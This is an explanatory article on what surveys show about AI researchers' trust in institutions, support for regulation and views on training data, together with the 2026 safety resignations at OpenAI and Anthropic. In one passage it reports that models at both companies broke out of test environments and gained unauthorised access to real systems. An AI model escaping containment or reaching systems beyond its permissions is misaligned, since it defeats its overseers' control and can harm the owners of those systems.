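# What machine learning researchers think about AI governance, regulation and the pace of development

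## The surveys and who answered them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2016, several teams have surveyed AI researchers about who should govern AI, how strict the rules should be, what researchers should publish, whether they should work for the military and how fast the field should move.

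Researchers can act on these opinions in ways that most people cannot. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues write in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can exert influence through their work, their advocacy and their choice of employer. They can turn down or quit a job at a company they distrust, leave a result unpublished if they think it is dangerous, or refuse to join a weapons project they object to. Governments also ask researchers for advice, since people close to a technology tend to notice its risks early. Scientists have had this kind of influence before, when they helped shape norms on nuclear weapons and on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Company staff sometimes act together, too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter to the US government about the pace of development,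 according to MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026).

Researchers can still be wrong about policy. Knowing how models work is different from knowing how a licensing regime works, and many researchers have money or a career at stake. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it.

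### What researchers want and what they expect

A researcher who thinks that AI progress should slow down is expressing an attitude, which is about what they want to happen. A researcher who gives even odds that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047 is making a forecast, which is about what they expect to happen. Someone can expect fast progress and dread it, or want it and doubt that it will come, so a forecast of disaster doesn't show that a researcher supports regulation.

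Forecasts and attitudes also have to be checked differently. Later events will show whether a forecast was right, but there is already reason to be careful with researchers' forecasts. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for the years, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half were given years and asked for the probabilities, and their answers put it 34 years away. Later events cannot show that an attitude was mistaken, but one can check whether the people who answered resemble those who did not, and whether the wording steered them.

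O'Donovan and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask researchers for forecasts, because this treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that it focused on how much to worry, when the field needs careful analysis of each risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding. That is a fair defence of asking for forecasts, but a government that wants to know whether researchers favour a rule still has to ask them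 about it.

Some questions mix what respondents value with what they expect to happen. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and they acknowledge that a respondent might choose "extreme" because a scenario seemed terrible or because it seemed likely. Pew Research Center asked people whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The answer depends on both how much regulation a person wants and how much they expect the government to deliver.

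### Five surveys

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so each team had to build its own sampling frame, the list of people it could invite to take the survey. Most teams built theirs from people who had published papers. The response rate is the share of those invited who answered.

The oldest of the five is the GovAI survey, named after the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation to which four of its six authors belonged. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published in 2018 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two best-known machine learning conferences. Grace and colleagues report that 2,652 people were invited, which would make the response rate about 20%. The results were published in 2021. The survey took place about three years before ChatGPT launched, so it is limited as evidence of current opinion, but it covers trust, publication and military work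 in more depth than the other four.

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, and the October 2023 round drew the most responses. Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They emailed 18,459 working addresses and offered a reward of $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. By 24 October, 2,778 people (15%) had responded. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work. Some researchers suspect that funders interested in existential risk influenced how the questions were framed. AI Impacts answers that it has little reason to please any funder because money for such surveys has been easy to find. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next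 round, from 2024.

The University College London (UCL) team, O'Donovan and colleagues, sampled more widely. They listed everyone who had posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, an online repository where scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. From these 165,226 authors they drew 99,516 at random and invited them between 20 June and 22 July 2024, in English and without payment. They analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. Of those who named a country, a quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes every questionnaire that someone started; the rate is 4% if only the analysed responses are counted. UK Research and Innovation, the British public research funder, paid for the work, according to UCL Centre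 for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first full account of the results.

Pew Research Center surveyed both AI experts and the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI expert as someone living in the United States who wrote for or spoke at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024 and whose work relates to AI. The survey firm SSRS, working for the Center, invited 7,933 such people and received answers from 1,013 (about 13%) between 14 August and 31 October 2024. The public sample was 5,410 US adults from a standing panel that the Center recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. They answered between 12 and 18 August 2024. Of the panel members invited to this survey, 91% answered, but the response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who refused to join the panel or dropped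 out of it. The Center weighted the public's answers to match the US population but could not weight the experts' answers in the same way, because nobody knows the make-up of the expert population.

The AAAI survey has the fewest respondents. Francesca Rossi, then president of the association, convened 24 experienced researchers to write about the future of AI research. To accompany their work, the association's staff prepared a questionnaire for its wider community. AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research environment, and just over half came from North America.

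The surveys drew their "AI researchers" from somewhat different groups, so differences in their results may reflect who was invited. The GovAI and AI Impacts respondents had all published at highly selective venues. The arXiv list includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. Pew's conferences range from NeurIPS to the AI in Finance Summit in New York and include two on ethics, FAccT and AIES. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized AI Impacts for leaving those two out.

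### How to read the answers

Many policy questions use a Likert scale, on which respondents rate a statement from strong disagreement to strong agreement, usually by choosing one of five points. O'Donovan and colleagues used such scales for several questions.

The neutral option makes the results easy to misreport. Suppose 1,000 people answer, of whom 450 agree, 300 choose "neither agree nor disagree" and 250 disagree. A newspaper could truthfully write that fewer than half agree, that supporters outnumber opponents by almost two to one, or that 64% of those who took a side are in favour. The 300 neutral answers are also ambiguous. Some respondents will have weighed the matter and found it balanced, while others will never have thought about it and wanted to move on. A separate "not sure" option, which Pew offered on several questions, helps to tell these groups apart.

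On some scales, choosing the midpoint expresses an opinion. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, from "much slower" to "much faster". The midpoint was the current speed, so respondents who chose it were endorsing the present pace.

AI Impacts explains that it showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of its 2,778 respondents, so that it could ask about many topics without exhausting anyone. Some readers have mistaken the resulting low counts for skipped questions, but on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Because each group was chosen at random, its answers are an unbiased estimate of what all the respondents would have said, though a less precise one. At the 95% confidence level, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points for a question with 2,704 answers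 and about 3.8 for one with 671. These margins reflect only random sampling and don't account for people who ignored the invitation.

Random assignment also lets a team test whether a question's wording affects the answers. In 2023, half of the people who were asked a question about AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and their answers did not differ from those of the other half.

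In the AAAI survey, the number of respondents varies by topic because people chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions on machine reasoning, and 79% of those called the subject relevant to their own research. Only 36% answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. People presumably picked topics they cared about, so the answers on any one topic may not represent even the full group of 475 respondents.

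### Who takes part

People who answer a survey about AI may care more about its future than those who don't, and with response rates of 20% or less, this could skew the results considerably. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation from AI Impacts, told Scientific American her guess was that such surveys attract junior people and those who want to be heard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts has done the most to reduce and measure this bias. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid everyone after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate. Grace and colleagues then compared public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People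 working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, so Mitchell was probably right about seniority, although citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of when machines would match people. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little about them gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the estimate was not produced by people especially worried about AI. It is weaker evidence about policy, where the shortage of industry staff could matter on any question that divides companies from universities. Pew Research Center got few answers at first, then added a $25 gift card and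 rewrote its invitation to stress the topic, which may have attracted the people who care most about AI. The UCL team offered no reward, and AI Impacts criticises it for reporting no effort to reduce or measure the bias.

All five surveys had closed by March 2025, and the field has changed a good deal since. Sources on later opinion are smaller or less fully documented. They include *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a November 2026 report on a survey of AI researchers.

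| Survey | When people answered | Who was asked | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML; 524 took part | Trust in institutions, review before publication, military work, safety research, forecasts |
| AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues; 2,778 took part | Forecasts, concern about future scenarios, safety research, preferred pace of progress |
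| UCL (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv; 4,260 responses analysed | Risks and benefits, responsibility for safe use, training data, the public's role |
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | August–October 2024 | US authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences (1,013) and US adults (5,410) | Effects on society and jobs, adequacy of regulation, confidence in government and companies |
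| AAAI panel (AAAI) | Published March 2025 | The association's community; 475 took part | Seventeen research topics, including ethics and safety, artificial general intelligence and geopolitics |

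## Which institutions AI researchers trust

The GovAI survey provides the most detailed measure of researchers' trust. In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that various organisations "were in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to rate how much they trusted each one "to do so in the best interests of the public". Respondents could answer "no trust at all" (scored 0), "not too much trust" (1), "a fair amount of trust" (2), "a great deal of trust" (3) or "I don't know".

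The list had 21 entries. Ten were technology companies: Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese firms Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. Six were the governments and militaries of the United States, China and the country where the respondent did research. The list also included the United Nations (UN), the European Union (EU) and a hypothetical intergovernmental AI research organisation similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The remaining entries were non-governmental scientific organisations, such as the AAAI, and the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Each respondent saw only five entries, chosen at random, so most institutions have between 99 and 134 ratings.

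### Intentions, competence and authority

A researcher who trusts an institution with AI might believe that it wants to serve the public, that it is able to, or that it has the right to make decisions on everyone's behalf. Someone can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. For example, a researcher might think that an army is very good at building AI systems but should never build them, or that a small charity means well but has nobody who understands the technology.

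Respondents to the GovAI question had to imagine that each organisation already had great influence, so a high score does not show that they wanted that organisation in charge. Someone could give the EU the top score while believing that it should not run AI development, or that it will never get the chance.

The trust ratings combine views of an institution's intentions and its competence. A respondent could answer "not too much trust" for Facebook because it seems capable but selfish, and give the same answer for the UN because it seems well-meaning but slow. These problems call for different remedies, since outside rules and penalties might restrain a selfish company but would do little for an agency that lacks money and engineers.

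### The 2019 ranking

| Institution | Mean score (0–3) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 104 |
| Intergovernmental AI research organisation | 2.08 | 114 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 114 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 103 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 122 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 113 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 118 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | 99 |
| Google | 1.35 | 131 |
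| Government of the country where they do research | 1.33 | 100 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 117 |
| US government | 0.94 | 113 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 108 |
| Military of the country where they do research | 0.83 | 106 |
| US military (researchers in the US only) | 0.73 | 56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 116 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 104 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 131 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 134 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 115 |
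| Chinese military (researchers in the US only) | 0.30 | 60 |

Only the two kinds of scientific organisation scored above 2 ("a fair amount of trust"). Zhang and colleagues describe trust in most Western technology companies as moderate. That description fits OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google, but Apple and Amazon scored close to 1 ("not too much trust"), and the average for all ten companies was 0.98. Researchers trusted the government of the country where they worked half a point more than its military.

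The Partnership on AI scored almost twice the company average even though technology companies belong to it. Researchers may have thought that companies behave better when academics and civil society groups are also members, or they may have been rating those other members.

The top score should be discounted somewhat because the AAAI is an association of AI researchers, so respondents who rated bodies like it were partly rating their colleagues. Academics were also more likely to take part, making up 80% of respondents but 68% of a random sample of non-respondents. The team reports that 17% of the 3,030 researchers contacted responded, slightly below the 20% implied by Grace and colleagues' figure.

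The low scores for Chinese institutions come mostly from people outside China. For instance, researchers working in the United States gave 60 of the 66 ratings of the Chinese military. Respondents who took their first degree in China trusted Chinese companies much more.

### How much a difference in score means

Zhang and colleagues published the mean trust scores without the share of respondents who chose each answer, so the shares in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people rate an institution, and 10 choose "a great deal of trust", 40 "a fair amount", 40 "not too much" and 10 "none at all". Their mean score is

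(10 × 3 + 40 × 2 + 40 × 1 + 10 × 0) ÷ 100 = 1.50,

which was OpenAI's score. Half of these people trust the institution at least a fair amount. To reach the EU's 1.98, the four shares could be 25, 50, 23 and 2, so that three quarters trust it at least a fair amount. Facebook's 0.58 could come from shares of 1, 10, 35 and 54, and then only 11 people in 100 do.

Most researchers seem to have held middling views of OpenAI. Its mean score of 1.50 could also have come from an even split between people with a great deal of trust and people with none, but the published standard error makes that unlikely. A standard error measures how much a mean would vary from one random sample to another, and it equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of answers. With 113 ratings, an even split between the extremes would give a standard error of about 0.14, while the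 milder shares in the example would give about 0.08, which matches the published figure. The true spread of views was probably a little wider than this suggests, because the team replaced "I don't know" answers with an average.

OpenAI scored 0.15 more than Google, the equivalent of 15 in 100 respondents each moving up one step on the scale. The margin of error for this comparison is about 0.21, so the gap could easily be due to chance and does not show that researchers trusted OpenAI more. There is stronger evidence that they trusted the EU more than the UN, which it outscored by 0.24. The team calculated that if researchers trusted the two equally, a gap this large would appear in only about one in a hundred surveys. The gap between OpenAI and Facebook is 0.92, almost a full step on the scale.

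### OpenAI and the international bodies

OpenAI had the highest score of any company, but the organisation has changed so much since 2019 that the score is a poor guide to what researchers think of it now. It started as a non-profit, and in March 2019 it announced that it would become a "capped-profit" company, a hybrid of a business and a non-profit. The survey took place six months later, so respondents could have taken that change into account, but they could not have foreseen ChatGPT. By September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and reportedly hoped for a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Anthropic has no score because former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, after the survey.

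Zhang and colleagues point out that the international organisations researchers trusted most had played a fairly small part in developing or managing AI. The survey did not ask for reasons. Researchers may have preferred these organisations because they neither sell products nor fight wars, or because they had never had to make unpopular decisions about AI. By 2019 the EU had already imposed strict data protection rules on technology companies, and it still scored higher than the UN, which had imposed none. This suggests that researchers were not simply rewarding inactivity. The score for the CERN-like organisation is harder to interpret, because the organisation did not exist and respondents could imagine it as they liked.

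Unlike Google, the UN was far from being in a position to shape advanced AI, and its score doesn't show whether researchers thought it ever could be. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has pointed to an earlier failure of this kind. In 1946 the United States offered the UN control of the atomic bomb, and within a year the plan had failed.

Bengio nevertheless addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, telling its members that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solution (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The next month, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Some prominent researchers evidently still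 look to international bodies, but their call for a new regulator suggests they think the existing ones lack the power to regulate AI.

### Later measures

No survey since 2019 appears to have asked AI researchers the same trust question, and none appears to have asked how much they trust AI safety institutes, the government bodies, first opened in 2023, that test advanced models. Pew Research Center's 2024 questions about confidence in government and companies come closest. But Pew used different wording and surveyed only experts in the United States, so comparing its results with the GovAI scores would not reveal a trend.

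Other recent surveys provide only indirect evidence about trust. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable general models). A researcher who trusted every company involved could still want this if they thought competition was forcing all the companies to hurry.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) uses AI Impacts' 2024 survey to answer the claim that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to raise their share price or keep out competitors. Most of the 1,580 respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and over half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is decent evidence that the warnings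 are sincere, but it doesn't show that researchers trust the people giving them to handle the danger well.

### The resignations of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Over the following months, several staff members resigned and publicly explained why they no longer trusted the industry's approach.

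Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, after three years of researching model training there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

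Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understand the dangers well but race anyway because they believe no competitor would be as responsible. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The GovAI scale would have reduced these views to one number for each company.

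Two senior researchers who still work at Anthropic agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science team, which works on making AI systems do what their designers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

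About two weeks before Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would harm it too much. He thinks Anthropic has been partly lucky to avoid an incident as serious as OpenAI's. If he is right, ranking companies by trustworthiness misses the main problem, because even a company with excellent intentions would face the same pressure.

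David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October, when The Atlantic published his essay. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that the company's culture was broken and that AI firms needed the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. This criticism of the company's method would hold even if everyone there meant well.

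OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Twin Cities News Talk's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns. OpenAI could cite this delay in its defense, since it shows that safety concerns can stop a launch there. But Robinson objects to the routine that leads up to launches, and one delay doesn't settle whether he is right about that.

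### Bengio's call to leave and the case for staying

On 8 October Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admits that for years he played down the dangers because he wanted to continue work he loved, and he grants that company staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of getting the next model ready to sell. He rejects the argument that a responsible company, or the United States, must get to self-improving AI first. He thinks that no company, and neither the United States nor its rival, is prepared to build it safely, and he doubts that governments will regulate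 in time.

Bengio has a stake in the matter too. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. When he wrote the letter, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He says in the letter that LawZero needs people like his readers, so he is recruiting from the companies he criticises, though this is no reason to dismiss his argument.

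*Against SURA*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the fullest case for staying. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the position that employees who think their company is reckless should quit and tell the world why. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause. Failing that, he wants the more careful companies to move as fast as they can and build a lead over the others. They would then use that lead to make their most powerful system safe, and release it only when a less careful rival was about to overtake them. On this view, a safety researcher who quits a careful company makes things worse, because the company's lead shrinks and fewer people are left to use it for safety work.

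The plan depends on trusting the leading company to want to stop racing once it is ahead, and to be capable of solving the safety problem in the time it has gained. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that this amounts to openly trying to dominate the technology, since both have the self-declared good side accelerate before the bad side catches up. Bengio similarly observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use such AI morally. They can't all be right, and employees have little way to check whether their own company is the exception.

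In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that quitting in public clearly works. The reaction to Coxon supports him, at least on attracting attention, since within days Senator Bernie Sanders was promising a bill to pause AI development. It is much less clear whether it will change what the companies do. Mowshowitz also thinks his practical disagreement with Alexander is smaller than it looks.

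In an interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon described a less hopeful reason for staying. He said many of his colleagues had accepted that the race would happen with or without them and had decided to make their own part of the work as safe as possible. Meanwhile, some safety-minded people have joined AI companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team studying the risks of advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

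### Why departures cannot replace a survey

Protest resignations don't show how many of a company's researchers distrust it. If three out of 1,000 resign, they may be the only ones who distrust the company, or hundreds of others may distrust it too but stay for the salary, for their colleagues, or in the hope of improving things from inside. Staying is weak evidence of trust, since Hubinger and Marks endorsed much of Coxon's warning and kept their jobs.

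Leaving can also be expensive. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of trying to profit from his warning. But the press may never hear from colleagues who share his doubts and can't give up the money as easily.

How many departures people hear about depends on public interest as well as researchers' opinions. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points out that researchers had been quitting over safety for years with little notice outside the field. Coxon's announcement spread because the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the public and AI's results in mathematics had impressed it. His posts reached 100 million people, but that number doesn't measure how many researchers agree with him.

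The people who resigned were not a representative sample of the field either. They worked at two companies, and Robinson led the writing of safety reports, so a survey of conference authors might never have invited him. Their accounts explain in detail why an insider might lose trust in an AI company, which a score between 0 and 3 cannot do. But they reveal very little about how researchers in general now regard Microsoft, the EU or their own governments. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the 2019 question with Anthropic and the safety institutes added, preferably with separate questions about intentions and competence.

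## What kinds of regulation AI researchers support

In 2019, researchers trusted the US government with advanced AI about as little as they trusted the average technology company. A researcher who thinks AI companies need oversight may therefore doubt that a legislature should provide it. The phrase "support for regulation" is too vague to describe that researcher's view, because it covers four questions: whether governments should regulate AI at all, whether they will do enough, which instrument they should use (disclosure rules, outside audits, licences, liability for harm, or bans), and whether the rules should apply to AI models, to particular uses of them, or to the data that companies train them on.

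People who agree that governments should regulate AI can disagree about which rules to adopt. One might want hospitals to pay for the harm a faulty diagnostic model causes, but want no limits on building models. Another might want the government to license every very large model, but have no opinion about whether hospitals should pay.

### Whether governments should regulate at all

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, six months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the respondents who took a side, 41% agreed with the statement "The development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments". The team left out a neutral midpoint to push people towards a position, but respondents could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too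 little or decline to answer.

Michael and colleagues meant the statement to be weak enough that anybody who wanted any regulation of NLP could agree with it. Many respondents evidently read more into it, commenting that their answer depended on the use, on whether the rules covered development or only deployment, and on whether general laws about privacy or energy counted. Someone who wanted strict rules for language models in hiring but none for research could not answer accurately. The team concluded that the field was generally sceptical of government regulation, but found the result hard to interpret beyond that.

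The sample is another reason for caution. It included 327 people who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences, about 5% of everyone who had done so. The team recruited them largely through Twitter and mailing lists, and 58% came from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association.

Of the same respondents, 74% thought that private firms had too much influence over the field, so at least roughly a third must have held that view without wanting governments to regulate. Respondents also guessed what percentage of the others would agree with the statement on regulation. The average guess was accurate, but 31% of respondents guessed 20% or less. Supporters of regulation who thought so few others agreed may have been reluctant to speak up.

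The AAAI survey, published in March 2025, appears to show more support. In it, 60.62% of respondents chose regulation as a key strategy for AI safety, behind education (74.38%) and technical research (71.88%). All three percentages match whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that about a third of the 475 participants answered the question. The difference between 41% and 61% is not good evidence that researchers have changed their minds since 2022, because respondents could choose several strategies, which is easier than agreeing that governments should regulate a whole field, and those who answered had picked ethics and safety as a topic. Some asked in their comments for legal accountability and enforceable standards. Others thought regulation would achieve little because nobody upholds existing standards.

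*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives a better idea of how much researchers' answers depend on the alternatives offered. It surveyed AI researchers in 2024 on how governments and developers should treat AI systems that might have experiences of their own, such as pain. About 250 researchers rated each option from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Option | Researchers' mean rating |
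|---|---|
| Governments should do nothing, now or in the future | −1.17 |
| Governments should ban such systems | −0.91 |
| Governments should discourage their development and deployment | −0.53 |
| Governments should encourage their development and deployment | −0.22 |
| Governments should regulate once such systems exist or soon will | −0.10 |
| Governments should regulate now | −0.09 |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 0.79 |

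Researchers disliked permanent inaction even more than a ban, yet no kind of government action had a positive average rating. They rated safeguards by developers much higher. The average for regulating now was close to zero because researchers disagreed, not because they were indifferent. The standard deviation was 1.35, close to the 1.41 that would result if equal numbers had chosen each of the five answers from −2 to 2. The public's average for the same option was 0.81. Conscious AI is a speculative topic, so these ratings are weak evidence of how researchers would regulate the systems companies sell today, but they show that researchers can reject "no regulation" without supporting any particular rule.

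O'Donovan and colleagues summarise Pew Research Center's 2024 results as showing that experts and the public both want more regulation. That reads a little too much into Pew's question, which was about whether the government will do enough. A respondent who expected almost nothing from Congress could choose "not far enough" while wanting only modest rules.

### Audits, liability and public ownership

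Researchers agree most on precautions that companies could take themselves. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts on 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt, including assessing a model's risks before releasing it, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and letting outsiders audit models. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices.

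The agreement is strong, but the sample was small, with 2,285 ratings in total, or about 46 for each practice. Respondents also didn't have to choose between practices or consider their costs, so the results show little about their priorities. Most importantly, the statements described what companies should do, and an expert who thinks audits are good practice may still oppose a law that requires them.

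The UCL survey provides limited evidence of researchers' views on liability. In the summer of 2024, two thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of an AI system should be "held responsible" for its effects on the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers have often found it easy to blame a technology's users. Respondents were also concerned about users. When the team asked what one thing worried them most, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. By "responsible", some respondents may have meant legally liable and others bound by professional ethics, and the creators could be engineers, their managers or the company.

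The most radical proposal that a large majority of researchers has supported appears in the AAAI survey and concerned public ownership of AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 82% thought AGI systems developed by private companies should be under public control. Ownership and control differ, since a government could own a company and leave its managers alone, or leave the shares in private hands and decide through licences what the company may do. A respondent who wanted either arrangement could have answered yes.

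Most respondents may have regarded the question as remote, because 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Nationalising a hypothetical technology is easier to support than nationalising an existing company. Still, 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, so support for public control wasn't an indirect way of opposing AGI development. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% wanted both continued research and public control of the result.

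The association's survey also asked respondents to choose between two aims for the field. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The question was about what researchers should work on, so the result doesn't show support for cautious laws, though it is sometimes read that way. Someone could prefer safer and more useful systems and still oppose regulation. The question also left respondents to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, which is what most arguments over regulation are about.

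### Training on other people's work

Developers train AI models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it made by people who never agreed to this use. The UCL survey team asked whether AI companies should be free to train on anything publicly available, should have to let creators opt out, or should need their permission first.

About a quarter of researchers would let companies train on any publicly available material, while more than 65% wanted some constraint. The strictest option allowed training only on material for which companies "have explicit permission to do so from the original creator". Among researchers in academic roles, 47% chose it, compared with 43% of those in industry, a difference that O'Donovan and colleagues did not find significant. Academics could support this rule without giving up much themselves, because the question was about companies. The industry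 figure is more informative because many of those respondents backed a rule that would restrict employers like their own.

For comparison, the team used a 2023 survey of the UK public by the research company Public First, in which 37% chose explicit permission. This makes the public look more permissive than researchers. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* gives the opposite impression by comparing the share who would allow training on any public data, which was 25% of industry researchers and 20% of the public. Both differences arise mostly because a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Without those answers, researchers and the public largely agree on this question. About 49% of the public, 49% of academics and 45% of industry researchers support explicit permission, and about 27% of the public and 26% of industry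 researchers support unrestricted training.

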